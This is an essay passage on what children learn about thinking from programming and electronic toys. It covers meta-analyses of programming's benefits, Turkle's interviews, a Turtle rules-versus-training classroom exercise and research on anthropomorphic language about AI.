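Reviews of many studies have found moderate benefits from learning to program. In 1991 Yuen-Kuang Liao and George Bright combined 65 studies of programming lessons, many of them on Logo, and found an average advantage of 0.41 standard deviations on tests of thinking skills. Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros (2019), in *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming*, combined 105 studies and found an average advantage of 0.49. If scores follow a bell curve, an average child who had learned to program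 would do better than about 69% of those who had not. The advantage was larger, 0.75, on tasks close to programming. These averages don't measure whether the children came to understand their own thinking, which was what Papert cared about. Papert (2005), in *You Can't Think About Thinking Without Thinking About Thinking About Something*, insisted that programming can support learning about thinking, which is "a very different claim" from saying that programming by itself improves thinking.

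### "Knowing is part of cheating"

Children also thought about thinking when they played with machines they had not programmed. Turkle, who worked with Papert, has interviewed hundreds of children about computers. In *Cyborg Babies and Cy-Dough-Plasm*, she describes an argument on a beach about Merlin, an electronic toy that played noughts and crosses. Its program usually played perfectly but occasionally made a mistake. Robert, who was seven, watched a friend win and copied the winning moves, but only drew. He called Merlin a cheater and threw it into the sand.

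Craig, aged six, said that Merlin didn't know whether it cheated, because it wasn't alive. Greg, aged eight, said that it cheated without knowing. Jenny, aged six, objected that "knowing is part of cheating". Her objection has the same form as the philosophers' claim that words need intentions behind them to have literal meaning.

In the 1920s Piaget found that children decide what is alive by how it moves. At first they count anything that moves, later only what moves by itself, and finally only what breathes and grows. The children Turkle studied argued instead about whether a machine could know, feel or cheat. She suggests this was partly because a child who opens an electronic toy finds only a chip, a battery and some wires, which don't show her how it works. Holly, aged 11, compared robots in a maze to Pinocchio when he was a live puppet but not yet a real boy, and called them "sort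 of alive".

The computer also affected how people described themselves. Turkle (2007), in *Authenticity in the age of digital companions*, reports that the first children to grow up with electronic toys spoke of computers as rational machines and of people as emotional machines. One of her students used computer terms to explain a slip that Freud had discussed, in which the chairman of a parliament opened a session by declaring it closed. Freud took the slip as a sign of what the chairman wanted, but the student thought that the chairman's brain had dropped a bit, the smallest unit of computer data.

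These stories show how some children reasoned, but they are weaker evidence that computers changed children's idea of life, because much else had also changed since the 1920s.

### Rules, examples and a bicycle

Turkle (2004) recalls that children asked whether a computer knew things on its own or had to be programmed. A trained network fits neither description. A class can see why by first writing rules that steer the Turtle to a light and then training it to get there.

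1. Write the rules. Papert's version is short. If the Turtle is pointing to the left of the light, turn right a little. If it is pointing to the right of the light, turn left a little. Move forward a little and repeat. One child reads the rules aloud and another acts as the Turtle. If she walks away from the light, somebody has probably swapped left and right, and the class can find the faulty line.
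2. Train a classifier. The new Turtle has one adjustable number, which starts at 30. It turns right if the light is more than that many degrees to its right, and otherwise turns left. When it wrongly turns left, the class lowers the number by 10. When it wrongly turns right, they raise it by 10. The teacher puts the light 25 degrees to the right, and the Turtle turns left, so the number falls to 20. It then gets lights at 40 degrees right, 50 left and 35 left correct, and training seems to be finished.
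3. Test it with a light 10 degrees to the right. The Turtle turns left, away from the light, and there is no faulty line to fix. The class has to notice that every example was far off to one side. After examples at 10 and 5 degrees to the right, the number falls to 0 and the Turtle turns the right way.
4. Ask which is more like learning to ride a bicycle.

Many children will probably choose the training, because riders improve through mistakes and can seldom say what they have learned. Few cyclists know that they steer slightly left before turning right, so a class that wrote rules for riding would almost certainly leave this out.

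The likeness is limited, though, because the class told the Turtle the right answer after every mistake, while a child who wobbles has to work out which of her movements caused it. Reinforcement learning is closer to how she learns. The child can also use advice, such as "look where you're going", and she keeps adjusting for as long as she rides.

Turing had already suggested the second approach in 1950. He proposed writing a program for a child's mind, which would be simpler than an adult's, and then educating it. Newell and Simon hoped to write down the steps of human thought. But if the mind is more like a trained network, those steps may exist only as the strengths of connections, and a person's account of them may be as unreliable as Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59.

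The two halves of the exercise teach a child different things about herself. To program the Turtle, she has to say exactly how she would do the task. To train it, she has to think about what its examples left out, and she can then ask what her own experience has left out. She can now also ask a chatbot to write the Turtle's program, which lets her get the square drawn without working out how she would walk one.

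### When machines "learn" and "understand"

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, was among the first computer scientists to worry about describing machines in human terms. In 1985 Edsger Dijkstra warned that people who talk about machines as if they were human end up talking about humans as if they were machines. He gave the example of articles on computer-assisted learning, which he thought reduced education to something like training Pavlov's dog.

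Baria and Cross think that the computer metaphor credits the mind with too little complexity and the computer with too much wisdom. They ask whom this helps and whom it harms. When COVID-19 vaccines first reached Stanford's medical centre, administrators got access before many front-line staff. The hospital blamed an "algorithm", and protesters in the lobby cursed it. The algorithm was a fairly simple formula designed by a few people, and Baria and Cross wonder whether the staff would have blamed the administrators if they had heard the word "formula" instead. They also cite research in which readers' attitudes to crime depended on whether a text called it a beast or a virus, but they have no direct evidence that the wording mattered at Stanford.

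Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested the effect of such wording. They edited seven or eight pages of published articles about language models or recommendation systems, which suggest what to watch or buy, into one version that used human terms and one that avoided them. Where the first said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", the second referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, American adults answered questions about AI, such as who is responsible when it causes harm, whether it will replace workers and whether people could lose control of it. A fifth group read unedited articles about the dangers of AI. The analysis covered 815 people.

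The wording made little or no difference. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, there was weak evidence that the wording affected one measure, whether AI will match human teachers. The articles about danger did change people's views in a single sitting, making readers more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make it safe.

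This counts against the idea that a few words describing AI in human terms in an article do much to change what adults think about it. It is weaker evidence about children, or about the effect of hearing for years that machines learn and understand, as Hou and colleagues partly acknowledge. The participants had presumably heard such language for years before they read the plain version. The questions were also mostly about AI's consequences rather than whether it has a mind, a judgment that did change when language models were presented as companions.

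A journalist probably does little harm by writing that a model "learned" to recognise tumours. Readers seem to respond more to what an article tells them than to its choice of verb, so it is more important to say who trained the model, on whose scans, and who decides what happens when it is wrong.
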